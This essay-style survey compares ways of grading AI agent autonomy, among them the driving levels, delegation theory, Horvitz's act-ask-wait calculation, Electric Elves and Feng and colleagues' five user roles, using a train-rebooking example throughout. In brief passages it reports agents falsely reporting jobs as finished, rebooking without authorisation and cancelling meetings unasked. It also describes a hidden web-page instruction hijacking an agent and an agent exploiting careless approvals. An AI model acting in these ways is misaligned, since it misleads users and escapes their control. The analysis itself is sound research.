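The distinction works well for agents. A loop with a limit of 20 passes always stops eventually, but it can leave the booking in any state. The developer could instead define the expected result as one valid ticket for Friday and a traveller who knows which train it is for. By that definition, an agent that cancels the old ticket and then locks itself out of the account has failed, even if it promptly sends a warning. If the railway's entire booking system goes down just after the cancellation, a warning may be all anyone can expect.

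### What to keep from the driving levels

The comparison with driving works for a narrow agent with a clear end state, but gets weaker as the task becomes more open. J3016 can leave out the choice of destination because a person supplies it. A traveller who asks an agent for an earlier, cheaper train leaves part of the goal for the agent to decide, such as whether a small saving justifies leaving two hours earlier. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out my trip" leaves it to decide even more of the goal.

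Stopping an agent also protects people less than stopping a car. Much of the danger from a car comes from its motion, so stopping it in a suitable place removes most of the risk. An agent can send a private document to the wrong person in one ordinary tool call, and stopping it afterwards does not get the document back. Stopping may not end the agent's activity either, since OpenClaw agents can schedule jobs to run later. Stopping a car can't undo a collision, but J3016 at least describes a state in which further harm is unlikely. For many software tasks, developers would also need to limit what the agent can do before anyone notices a problem.

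Supporters of the driving analogy can reply that J3016 was incomplete at first. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how it started as a shared technical vocabulary and later expanded to recognise the roles of people. Zhu, Wang and colleagues credit it with giving manufacturers, regulators and insurers a common language, including for questions of liability. The claim about liability needs some caution, because SAE International describes its levels as technical, not legal. According to the Stanford critique, people also often misquote the levels. Even so, a common vocabulary would help buyers compare products that vendors all call agents.

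The analogy is worth keeping mainly because it makes developers say who takes over when the system fails, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's definition of an agent requires. If a developer describes a ticket-changing feature as level 3, the traveller knows to stay reachable, whereas at level 4 they can switch off their phone and expect to have a valid ticket afterwards. A tester can check the level 4 claim by making the website fail halfway through a booking.

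SAE International requires a feature's description to include both its level and its permitted conditions, and agent developers would need to do the same. One product might be level 4 for changing single tickets on a particular railway, level 2 for claiming refunds, and have no level for requests its developer didn't plan for.

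## Autonomy as a relation: delegation and shared initiative in multi-agent research

A rebooking agent may be free to choose a train but not to decide whether the traveller goes. A single autonomy grade for the agent does not show that difference. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several programs and often several people work on related tasks, have tried to describe it since the 1990s. Many treat autonomy as a relation, in which a system is autonomous from someone with respect to a particular matter.

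### Autonomy over means and over goals

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, distinguishes two kinds of autonomy an agent can have, from its environment and from other agents. An agent is autonomous from its environment if a stimulus does not simply trigger its response. Its autonomy from other agents can be executive, meaning control over the means of reaching a goal, or motivational, meaning control over which goals to have. The rebooking agent has considerable executive autonomy because it picks the train and the order of steps, but almost no motivational autonomy because the traveller supplied the goal.

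In Castelfranchi's design, an agent believes information only if it is relevant and credible, and adopts someone else's goal only if doing so serves one of its own. Both conditions matter for language models, which take in instructions and information as the same kind of text. Suppose a booking website contains a hidden line telling any software that reads it to buy a first-class ticket. Feng and colleagues would count an agent that complies as autonomous because it acted without the traveller's involvement, but it is not autonomous from whoever wrote the line.

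### Kinds of delegation and kinds of help

How much an agent may decide depends largely on how its task was worded. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a 1999 symposium paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi use "client" for the person who delegates and "contractor" for the agent that does the work. In weak delegation, the client relies on something the contractor will do anyway, without any agreement between them. A traveller delegates weakly when they know that the railway automatically refunds delayed passengers and count on getting the money. Strict delegation requires the contractor to know about the task and accept it.

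Delegation can also be closed or open. "Change my ticket to the 15:10 and pay with the saved card" is closed, because it specifies the whole task. "Get me there earlier for less" is open, because it gives only the desired result. "Change it if it's worth it" is more open still, because the agent also has to decide whether the change is worth it. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that clients often delegate openly because they can't specify the task fully, as well as to save effort. Some of the necessary information turns up only along the way, such as that the cheapest train has sold out.

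They divide autonomy over means more finely than Castelfranchi did. An agent with executive autonomy, in their narrower sense, carries out a plan that somebody else has fully specified, while one with planning autonomy chooses its own plan for a given goal. An agent with goal autonomy may also have or find goals of its own. The same rebooking agent has planning autonomy if the traveller asks for an earlier, cheaper train, but only executive autonomy if the traveller names the 15:10.

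The client can also check the result or leave that to the contractor, a third party or nobody. Falcone and Castelfranchi consider an agent that checks its own work more autonomous than one whose client checks it. It may also be less reliable, as the *Agents of Chaos* agents were when they reported jobs as finished that were not. In *The human in the loop of a delegated agent* (2001), Falcone and Castelfranchi add the contractor's freedom to reopen negotiations. An agent uses this freedom when it replies that no train is both earlier and cheaper and asks which matters more.

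The contractor can also change its own autonomy by doing less or more than the client asked. The table lists the paper's kinds of help, with examples involving trains. The paper mentions sub-help without defining it, so the first row uses the term's ordinary meaning.

| Kind of help | What the contractor does | Train example |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-help | Less than the client asked | Finds the 15:10 but does not book it |
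| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Changes the ticket to the 15:10 |
| Overhelp | What the client asked, and more | Also moves the taxi booking to match |
| Critical help | Reaches the result by a different plan | Finds that a refund and a new ticket cost less than a change, and does that |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and does more | Gets the refund, buys the new ticket and moves the taxi |
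| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, instead of doing the task | Keeps the 17:40 because the traveller's calendar shows a meeting at three |

Hyper-critical help, like that of a guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car, can be the most useful kind but is also the easiest to get wrong. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect clients to accept most extra help, but they describe two sources of conflict. The contractor may damage a plan it only partly knows, for example by moving a taxi that a colleague was going to share. The help may also succeed but exceed what the contractor was entitled to do. An assistant that stops at the confirmation button avoids most of these conflicts because the client sees the extra help before it takes effect.

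### An agent's share of a decision

Wooldridge and Jennings required an agent to operate without direct intervention, but no agent is free of every kind of intervention. Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, distinguish three kinds: others can change the agent's surroundings, influence its beliefs or take part in deciding how it pursues its goals. They base their measure of autonomy on the third. An agent's autonomy for a particular goal is the degree to which the process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent, human or artificial.

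People disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous. Barber and Martin, who use it as an example, suggest that these people are thinking of different goals. The thermostat keeps a room within a temperature range by itself, but it does not choose the temperature. Once people grade its autonomy separately for each goal, the remaining disagreement is about which goal matters most.

Slides by Barber, Martin and Graser (2002) put the degrees of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 an agent is command-driven and makes no decisions. At 1 it plans alone, and may also give orders to others. True consensus, where team members share the decisions, is in the middle. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, say the measure falls in proportion to the number of agents that take part. Taken literally, this gives the rebooking agent a score of 1 for finding fares if nobody else is involved, and 1/2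 for choosing the train if it must agree on one with the traveller. The score drops to 1/3 if the traveller's employer also has a say. The agent scores 0 for the decision to travel on Friday.

By Barber and Martin's definition, an agent loses autonomy when the user makes a decision for it, but not when the user only gives it information. Suppose the agent asks which train would suit a traveller. The reply "My meeting ends at three" influences the agent's beliefs but leaves the choice to the agent, whereas "Take the 15:10" makes the choice for it. A scale based on the user's involvement would count the two replies the same, because both take the same amount of the traveller's attention.

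Counting decision-makers is a crude way to measure control, though, because a traveller who approves every proposal without reading it would count as an equal decision-maker despite having almost no influence over the decision.

### Agents that generate their own goals

Luck and colleagues are stricter, requiring an autonomous agent to generate its own goals. They trace those goals to motivations, standing preferences that do not specify a particular state of affairs. Greed, for instance, is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce. Motivations can change in strength, as hunger grows when an agent goes without food.

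Agents can adopt goals from one another, but a chain of adopted goals has to start with some agent, and Luck and colleagues call only the agents that start one "autonomous". In the train example, this is the traveller, who remains autonomous even while depending on the rebooking agent. The rebooking agent counts as an agent because it serves someone's goal, but it is not autonomous, however many trains it compares unsupervised. It sets itself smaller goals, such as finding out the change fee, but these derive from the goal it was given.

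The condition is harder to apply to an agent with a standing instruction. Suppose the traveller says "Keep my travel costs down" and the agent, weeks later, decides to change Friday's ticket. The instruction works much like a motivation, since it specifies no end state and produces new goals as fares change. It came from the traveller, but that alone can't disqualify it, because in Luck and colleagues' own examples a designer gives an agent motivations such as safety or curiosity. By this reasoning, a fairly simple fare-watcher could count as autonomous while a sophisticated agent working on a single request would not.

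Luck and colleagues treat their notion of autonomy as absolute, so a system either generates goals or does not. They accept independence from others as a practical approximation that allows degrees. The approximation is more useful for deciding what a product that changes tickets may do unsupervised, because nearly every such product works on goals that a customer has supplied.

### Direct control or delegation: the 1997 debate

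Researchers on user interfaces were meanwhile arguing about whether people should delegate to software at all. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) announced a debate on this question at CHI 97, a conference on human-computer interaction. Pattie Maes of MIT argued for agents and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland for direct manipulation, with Jim Miller of Apple as referee.

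In direct manipulation, people act on visible objects and immediately see the result, as when someone drags a file into a folder. A railway timetable could have sliders for price and departure time, with trains appearing and disappearing as the traveller moves the sliders. The case for this approach in the press release from CHI 97 (1997) is that it had a twenty-year record of solving difficult interface problems, and that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, which autonomous agents do not provide as well.

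The two positions were closer than the debate format suggested. Knouf, a student who wrote about the debate for an MIT course, reports Maes as saying that users were meant to see what the agents produced, not the agents themselves. Knouf points out that users would then need direct manipulation to work with the results. Knouf also thought that Shneiderman's examples came from highly structured subjects. Sliders suit a train timetable, for example, but it is hard to imagine using them for a request like "sort out my trip".

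Eric Horvitz of Microsoft proposed combining the two approaches in 1999. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* sets out twelve principles for software in which either the user or the system can take the next step. For example, the system should consider how uncertain it is about the user's goal, and when uncertain, it should prefer to do less and do it correctly. Users should also be able to start or dismiss the automation easily.

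Horvitz's test system, LookOut, worked inside the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it could not work out the day, it displayed the whole week. LookOut initially learned to make these estimates from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

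### When to act, ask or wait

LookOut's choice follows from a short calculation. Suppose an assistant reads a message moving Friday's meeting to an earlier time, and estimates a probability *p* that the traveller now wants an earlier train. If it rebooks unasked, the traveller may or may not have wanted that. If it does nothing, the same two possibilities apply. Horvitz gives each of the four outcomes a utility, a score from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. For example:

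| | Traveller wants the change | Traveller does not |
|---|---|---|
| System acts | 1 | 0 |
| System does not act | 0.4 | 1 |

Failing to act when the traveller wants the change scores 0.4 rather than 0 because the traveller can still rebook by hand. The expected utility of each option is the average of its two scores, weighted by their probabilities:

Acting: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Not acting: *p* × 0.4 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − 0.6*p*

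The options are equally good when *p* = 1 − 0.6*p*, so 1.6*p* = 1 and *p* = 0.625. The system should act if *p* is above this threshold and not if it is below. More generally, let *B* be what the user gains from wanted action (here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6) and *C* what the user loses from unwanted action (here 1 − 0 = 1). The threshold is then *C* / (*B* + *C*), or 1 / 1.6 in this case. It rises as *C* increases and falls as *B* increases.

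The system can also ask. Suppose the interruption reduces the value to the traveller by 0.2 whatever the answer is, and the system then does the right thing. Asking is then worth 0.8 at every value of *p*. Not acting is worth 1 − 0.6*p*, so asking is better than not acting when *p* is above about 0.33. Asking is better than acting when *p* is below 0.8.

| Probability that the traveller wants the change | Not acting | Asking | Acting | Best option |
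|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Act |

A different message is enough to move the system from 0.5, where it behaves as an assistant, to 0.9, where it behaves as an agent, without any change to its model, tools or settings.

The thresholds also depend on the circumstances. If the railway refunds mistaken bookings, so that an unwanted change scores 0.6 instead of 0, the system should act without asking once *p* exceeds 0.5 rather than 0.8. If the traveller is giving a talk and an interruption lowers the score by more than 0.375, asking is never the best option, and the original threshold of 0.625 applies again. Horvitz let users adjust the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Mutlu still teaches the scheme to interaction design students in 2026, as a choice between "Act, Ask, and Wait".

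Estimating the probability is harder than doing the arithmetic. If an agent estimates 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6, it will act with an expected utility of 0.6, although asking would have been worth 0.8. In a review of language-model agents, Rathnayake (2026) finds that they often carry out tasks competently but struggle to determine when to act, when to pause and when to involve a person. This weakness is in the agents' estimates, so a better formula would not fix it.

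Horvitz's calculation also assumes that the user answers. If a LookOut user ignored the question, the system apologised and disappeared, which was harmless because the user could still open the calendar. An agent can't withdraw like this when people are waiting for its decision.

### Electric Elves

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a group of software assistants that researchers at the University of Southern California used in their own office, running around the clock from June 2000. Each person had an agent called Friday, which communicated with the other Fridays. The system could make four decisions itself or pass them to a person: whether a user would get to a meeting on time, whether a user was willing to take on a role such as giving a talk, when to close the bidding for that role, and what to order for lunch.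 *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (USC Viterbi, 2001) reports that when satellite positioning showed that Milind Tambe, who led the research group, was stuck in traffic after an airport trip, his agent had the meeting postponed.

Scerri and colleagues call this adjustable autonomy: an agent changes how much it decides for itself as the situation changes. In the first version, Friday learned from each user's past choices. It built one set of rules for what to do and another for when to leave the decision to the user. If the rules told it to ask, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues sat in a meeting room while a question went unanswered. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. This helped, but it also led to some bad mistakes:

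- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered Tambe for a presentation that Tambe did not want to give.

When the time limit expired, the decision went back to Friday even if Friday wasn't equipped to make it. Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. For example, Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting to allow more time, ask again and only then decide. To compare strategies, they calculated expected utility as Horvitz had, but included the chance of a reply at each moment and the growing harm of keeping others waiting. The table gives some of their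 results, in units that have no meaning outside the model.

| Situation | Friday decides alone | Asks and waits indefinitely | Asks, then decides | Asks, postpones, then decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

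In this model, always waiting for permission is by far the worst choice, despite seeming cautious, because waiting burdens the other participants so much. Asking first and then deciding is much better than deciding alone for the small meeting, but no better for the large one, probably because the absent user is unlikely to answer in time.

The working system calculated the best action for each of 2,800 possible states of a meeting, and could not postpone the same meeting more than three times. For some meetings, its plan was to ask the user, wait, and then postpone by 15 minutes if there was no reply. Friday could therefore act as an assistant at first and as an agent a few minutes later, on the same decision. When Scerri and colleagues varied the penalties for its actions, Friday asked most often when the penalties were intermediate. It could decide alone when errors did little harm, and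 it could not risk a slow reply when waiting did great harm.

Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays by itself. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four mistakes recurred. The remaining errors were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. They also found that three lines of code made nearly the same decisions as the full calculation about closing the bidding on presentations, where the stakes hardly varied from week to week.

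These results come from about ten users in the research group that built the system, and they were probably more patient with it than other office workers would be. No controlled study compared the two versions. Still, the original mistakes were specific, and the new method addressed each one, for instance by assigning a large penalty to a wrong cancellation in the calculation.

Users also wanted to influence the calculation. Some forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime, and some required Friday to ask in certain situations, much as Anthropic's users can now require approval for a payment. Others were uncomfortable that the system continually posted their location on a web page, and *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) later listed privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons. Some users started arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday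 decided that they were late and postponed the meeting.

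## Scales based on the user's role

Friday could change its user's role partway through a decision by first asking the user and then deciding alone. In Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, the developer chooses the role in advance. The user is an operator at L1, a collaborator at L2, a consultant at L3, an approver at L4 and an observer at L5.

### The five roles

| Level and user's role | Who plans | How the user can intervene | What the developer must provide |
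|---|---|---|---|
| L1. Operator | The user | Starts or approves each action | A way to call on the agent or approve its actions |
| L2. Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan or the work, or takes over at any point | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress |
| L3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Pauses the agent, comments and requests changes | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
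| L4. Approver | The agent | Accepts or rejects proposals and helps when the agent is stuck | Approval requests for consequential actions, on conditions the user can adjust |
| L5. Observer | The agent | Switches the agent off | An emergency off-switch |

An L1 agent waits for the user or makes suggestions, while an L2 agent can work on one part of the job while the user works on another. At L3, the user may no longer be able to take over the work directly and has to ask the agent for changes. An L4 agent no longer asks for preferences, only for permission or for help when it is stuck. An L5 agent doesn't ask even when it is stuck, but keeps trying or finds a way around the problem.

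Feng and colleagues describe one agent at each of these five levels to show that a developer can choose among them freely. The agent has the same model and tools each time, and the user makes the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At L3 the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At L4 it picks a bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm.

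The train booking can have the same five versions. Suppose the agent can read the booking, search the timetable, look up fees and rebook, all in a browser window the traveller can see.

- *L1.* The traveller decides to start with Friday's timetable and asks the agent to hide the trains that cost more. They choose the 15:10, ask for the change fee, then tell the agent to make the change.
- *L2.* The agent drafts a plan, and the traveller crosses out one step and keeps the choice of train for themselves. While they check their calendar, the agent looks up the fees. The traveller can take over the browser whenever they like.
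- *L3.* The agent runs the search and asks whether leaving earlier matters more than saving money. The traveller answers by message and can ask it to look again, but cannot click in the browser.
- *L4.* The agent settles on the 15:10 and asks for a yes or no before it pays.
- *L5.* The agent rebooks and pays. If the 15:10 sells out, it tries another train. The traveller can read the log or switch the agent off.

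The developer has changed only the interface and the rules for when the agent must wait. This is what Feng and colleagues mean when they call autonomy a design decision.

The scale does not separate assistants from agents. Feng and colleagues call the system an agent at all five levels, and their examples of L1 include Microsoft Copilot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of products, set its minimum at L2, which it interpreted in practice as the ability to reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

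When the user has to click to approve an action, the level still depends on who did the planning. The form-filling assistant that picks a train and waits for the traveller to confirm is close to L4, because it did the planning. If the traveller had picked the train and asked only for help with the form, the assistant would be at L1, even with the same click.

A low level also doesn't guarantee that a person is involved, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, and that can be another AI system. For example, a railway's booking agent could count as L1 because it asks permission for every step, even though the traveller's own L5 agent gives that permission.

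### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The body could be a government institute, a non-profit organisation or a company. The process would work like this:

1. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. They model it on the safety case, which argues from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting.
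2. The certifying body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the body issues a digital certificate that other developers and other agents can read. If not, the developer revises the agent or the case.
4. The developer renews the certificate when the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment change, with a quicker review for minor updates.

A ticket-changing agent certified at L4 would need a new review if its developer added a tool for claiming refunds, because the tool creates new situations in which the agent should ask the user. Developers update models and tools often, so most renewals would probably have to go through the quick review.

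Certificates could help examiners focus on the abilities that matter most at each level. An examiner might test an L4 or L5 agent mainly on long-term planning, and an L2 or L3 agent mainly on how well it judges when to consult the user. Certificates could also help developers combine agents. In a group of only L1 agents, every agent would wait for instructions, while a group of L5 agents might hardly communicate, which would make it hard to steer or audit.

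An example from Feng and colleagues suggests that a certificate would be a poor safety rating on its own. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money by itself, while an L4 agent can do so only after a user gives a simple approval. The two agents pose similar risks, but a test that withholds the approval records a success for the L5 agent and a failure for the L4 agent. Feng and colleagues use the example to criticise safety tests that record only whether an agent completed a task alone. It also shows that a one-level difference between two certificates may mean little in practice.

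### Measuring the level by how much help an agent needs

A certifying body needs a way to check a developer's claim. Feng and colleagues think reading the code, as Cihon and colleagues did, is a useful first step but misses how the agent and user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI system stands by to help.

The examiner first sets a success rate, *T*, and runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reaches *T*, it is rated L5. If it falls short, a standby user approves or rejects its proposals in the next round, as at L4. If it falls short again, the user also gives advice, as a consultant would, and the user's involvement keeps increasing each round until the agent reaches *T*. The user logs this involvement, and the examiner assigns a level based on the kind of help in the log. An L1 result takes five rounds, so the examiner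 can save effort by starting at the expected level and moving up or down.

Suppose the test consists of 100 ticket changes and *T* is 90%. The agent gets 70 right alone, 84 with approvals and 93 when it can also ask about preferences, so it is L3. If the developer then replaces only the model with a better one, and the new version gets 92 right alone, it is L5. With *T* at 80%, the old version would have been L4.

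This result conflicts with Feng and colleagues' definition, under which autonomy depends on how much user involvement the designers intended. The interface and the rules for asking are the same in both versions, and only the model's capability has changed. The conflict seems to arise because Feng and colleagues describe the evaluation in two different ways. They write that it should measure the involvement an agent requests, but the procedure finds the least involvement the agent needs. An agent may request much more help than it needs if it is cautious, or much less if it is overconfident.

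They can partly reply that if the scaffold blocks every payment until someone clicks, the agent cannot complete a single booking in the first round, however good its model is. The evaluation therefore detects restrictions that the software enforces. It is less reliable when the model is only instructed to ask, because a model that gets no answer may guess correctly. It also can't grade a bad agent that accepts no input. That agent is L5 by design, but it fails the first round and cannot receive the help offered in the second.

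One fix would be to keep the standby user available throughout, let the agent decide when to ask the user, and report these requests separately from the agent's success rate. The log that Feng and colleagues already call for would supply most of the data.

Another approach is to give each system two grades. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme for use at ExxonMobil that first assesses what an agent can do. That grade sets an upper limit on its autonomy, and reviewers then decide how much to allow within that limit, considering the possible harm, whether actions are reversible and who is accountable. Zheng and colleagues compare this to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs sign-off. They also object that the five user roles come with no explicit method for assessing an agent's inherent capabilities. Feng and colleagues'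 assisted evaluation is arguably such a method, although they present it as a measure of autonomy.

The evaluation also assumes that more help leads to better results. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption by running the same tasks at several settings, from full automation to work led by a person. It used five language models and six kinds of task, including airline bookings. An equal partnership succeeded on up to 65.4% of the tasks that had failed under full automation.

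In one task, the user wanted to move a booking to the cheapest economy flights a day later. Under full automation, the agent asked no questions, kept the original business-class cabin and changed the booking without authorisation. When the agent acted as an equal partner, it asked about the cabin and got permission, and the task succeeded. The task also succeeded when the person led, but it took 50% more turns.

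Wu and colleagues found that human involvement beyond an equal partnership brought smaller gains and sometimes made results worse. The value of an intervention also depended on its timing and on who was helping. An examiner who starts in the middle and adds help after every failure might therefore overlook that the agent could have passed with less. The grade could also change with a different standby user. In defending L5, Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that people can introduce errors into work too complex for them to follow.

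### The off-switch and the approval button

The top level, L5, is very strict because an L5 agent accepts no input. Suppose an agent has changed 200 tickets without asking anything, and the traveller could have sent it a correction at any time but never did. That agent is not L5, because it accepts corrections, and it doesn't fit L4 well, because it never asks for approval. Many products with a chat box could fall between the two levels.

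Feng and colleagues could reasonably reply that the unused channel still matters, just as an emergency brake makes a train safer even if no passenger pulls it. A scale of design should therefore record that the channel exists. But this reply leaves the agent without a clear level. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), which adapts the scale for regulated work such as public administration, the L5 user monitors the agent "and can intervene". The ticket agent fits that wording, but "L5" then describes different amounts of protection depending on which version a developer follows.

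L4 has a different weakness, which is that users may approve requests without paying attention, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn. If a user carelessly approves every request, the agent behaves much like an L5 agent, even though it is still certified as having a human check. Feng and colleagues raise this as an open question, and add that an agent working against its user's interests might exploit the user's inattention to gain more freedom. They could also answer that the scale grades the opportunity to refuse, and that no design can make someone use it. Letting users choose which actions need approval may help, if it leaves them with few enough requests to consider each one. But the agent still has to recognise consequential actions that the user did not list.

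A user's approval doesn't make a mistake easier to undo. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, regardless of who authorised it. A non-refundable ticket is still non-refundable if the user approved the purchase, so an L4 agent that buys one may need tighter limits than an L5 agent that only reads timetables.

### From tool to agent: the earlier scheme

Feng and colleagues built on a scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. The paper grades AI systems by performance, by whether they are narrow or general, and by autonomy. Its autonomy levels describe the AI's role. For each level, the paper estimates the capability that would "unlock" it, meaning that people could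 successfully deploy and adopt a system in that role.

The performance grades compare a system with people. "Emerging" means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "expert" and "exceptional" mean at least as good as 50%, 90% and 99% of skilled adults, and "superhuman" means better than everyone.

| Level and AI's role | Train example | Capability that would probably unlock it |
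|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The traveller changes the ticket at a counter | None |
| 1. Tool | A translation app reads a foreign timetable | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | A model summarises the fare rules when asked | Expert narrow AI or emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | The traveller and the AI work out together what to change | Expert narrow AI or competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the traveller gives guidance | Expert AGI |
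| 5. Agent | The AI handles the change by itself | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

"Consultant" refers to the AI in this scheme and to the user in Feng and colleagues' later one. Here the AI responds when asked, so the level is low. In the later scheme the agent leads the task and consults the user, so the level is higher. Consultant therefore ranks below collaborator here but above it in the later scheme. Anyone who describes a product as "consultant level" has to say whether the consultant is the AI or the user. Lassiter and Bent include both scales in their survey and label one by the agent's role and the other by the user's.

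The two groups disagree less about capability than they first appear to, because both let designers choose less autonomy than a model could handle. Morris and colleagues write that new capabilities make new kinds of interaction possible "but do not determine them". They recommend keeping lower levels available even when higher ones are possible, much as a learner driver might need a car that doesn't drive itself.

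The two scales differ more about the top level. For Morris and colleagues, a level 5 agent acts in line with what people want without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. This requires good judgement, so a reckless agent that never asks cannot reach level 5, though it could be L5 on the later scale. A level 5 agent that asks before making an expensive purchase would drop to L4 or lower on the later scale.

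In the 2024 revision of their paper, Morris and colleagues listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". People have since given such assistants considerable freedom. The OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* are one example, and they reported unfinished jobs as done. Developers evidently build for a level of autonomy before it is unlocked, so a scale that describes what an agent may do has to cover systems that fail at their tasks as well as those that work.

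### How much involvement workers want

Both schemes start from the system. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, start from the job and ask how much of a person's involvement it calls for. Their Human Agency Scale has five levels:

- *H1.* The AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- *H2.* The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- *H3.* Agent and person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
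- *H4.* The agent needs human input to complete the task.
- *H5.* The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues number their levels in the opposite direction from Feng and colleagues, so H1 is closest to L5. Shao and colleagues do not treat either end of their scale as better.

The study covered 844 tasks that people do on computers, taken from a US government database of occupations. Between January and May 2025, it surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations, with at least ten people in each. Participants first talked about their work in a short recorded interview. They then rated only tasks they knew, after considering questions such as whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. Separately, 52 AI specialists rated what agents could do at the time, with at least two specialists per task.

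For the two main questions, workers rated on five-point scales how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely, and how much collaboration between them and the system the task would need.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Tasks that workers, on average, were positive about automating | 46.1% |
| Occupations where workers most often chose H3 | 45.2% (47 of 104) |
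| Tasks where workers and specialists chose the same level | 26.9% |
| Tasks where workers chose more human involvement than specialists | 47.5% |
| Tasks where workers chose less | 25.6% |

Workers most often wanted automation to free up time for more valuable work. Attitudes varied widely between fields, and workers in arts, design and media were positive about automating only 17.1% of tasks. The specialists rated 16 occupations as mostly H1, including travel agents, whose work is closest to the train example.

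In the second question, workers rate how much collaboration the task would need for a good result, but Shao and colleagues interpret the answers as the level of involvement workers want. A worker who would happily hand over a dull task might still choose H4 because they expect the AI to get it wrong. Distrust of AI's accuracy or abilities was the most common concern among the 28% of participants who voiced fears or other negative feelings about using it at work.

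The gap between workers and specialists may therefore be partly a disagreement about what AI can do. That part should shrink as workers gain experience with systems that perform well, but any part that comes from wanting to stay involved for its own sake might not. The survey cannot separate the two. The specialists also agreed only partly with one another on the human agency levels, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They were rating the agents of early 2025, so their ratings have probably become outdated faster than the workers' have.

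## One scale or several dimensions

The user's role is only one difference between an assistant and an agent. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent works unsupervised but can only do arithmetic, while the form-filling assistant can access a traveller's booking but has to wait for the user to click. Which of them is more of an agent depends on whether supervision matters more than what a system can access and do. Since 2023, several research groups have avoided that choice by grading systems on separate properties.

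### Characteristics that increase agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- *Underspecification.* How far the system can reach a goal when nobody has specified how.
- *Directness of impact.* How far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
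- *Goal-directedness.* How far it behaves as if someone had built it to meet a measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning.* How far its decisions depend on one another, or its predictions reach into the future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest. Neither system affects much beyond the review itself, so they differ mostly in underspecification and planning. A retrieval assistant that writes its own timetable searches differs from an ordinary search box in the same way.

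Chan and colleagues consider autonomy closest to directness of impact, but they do not equate autonomy with agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but say they lack agency.

Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI published a similar list later in 2023. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) summarises it as goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Environmental complexity has no counterpart in Chan and colleagues' list, though the ALFUS framework for robots had already graded it.

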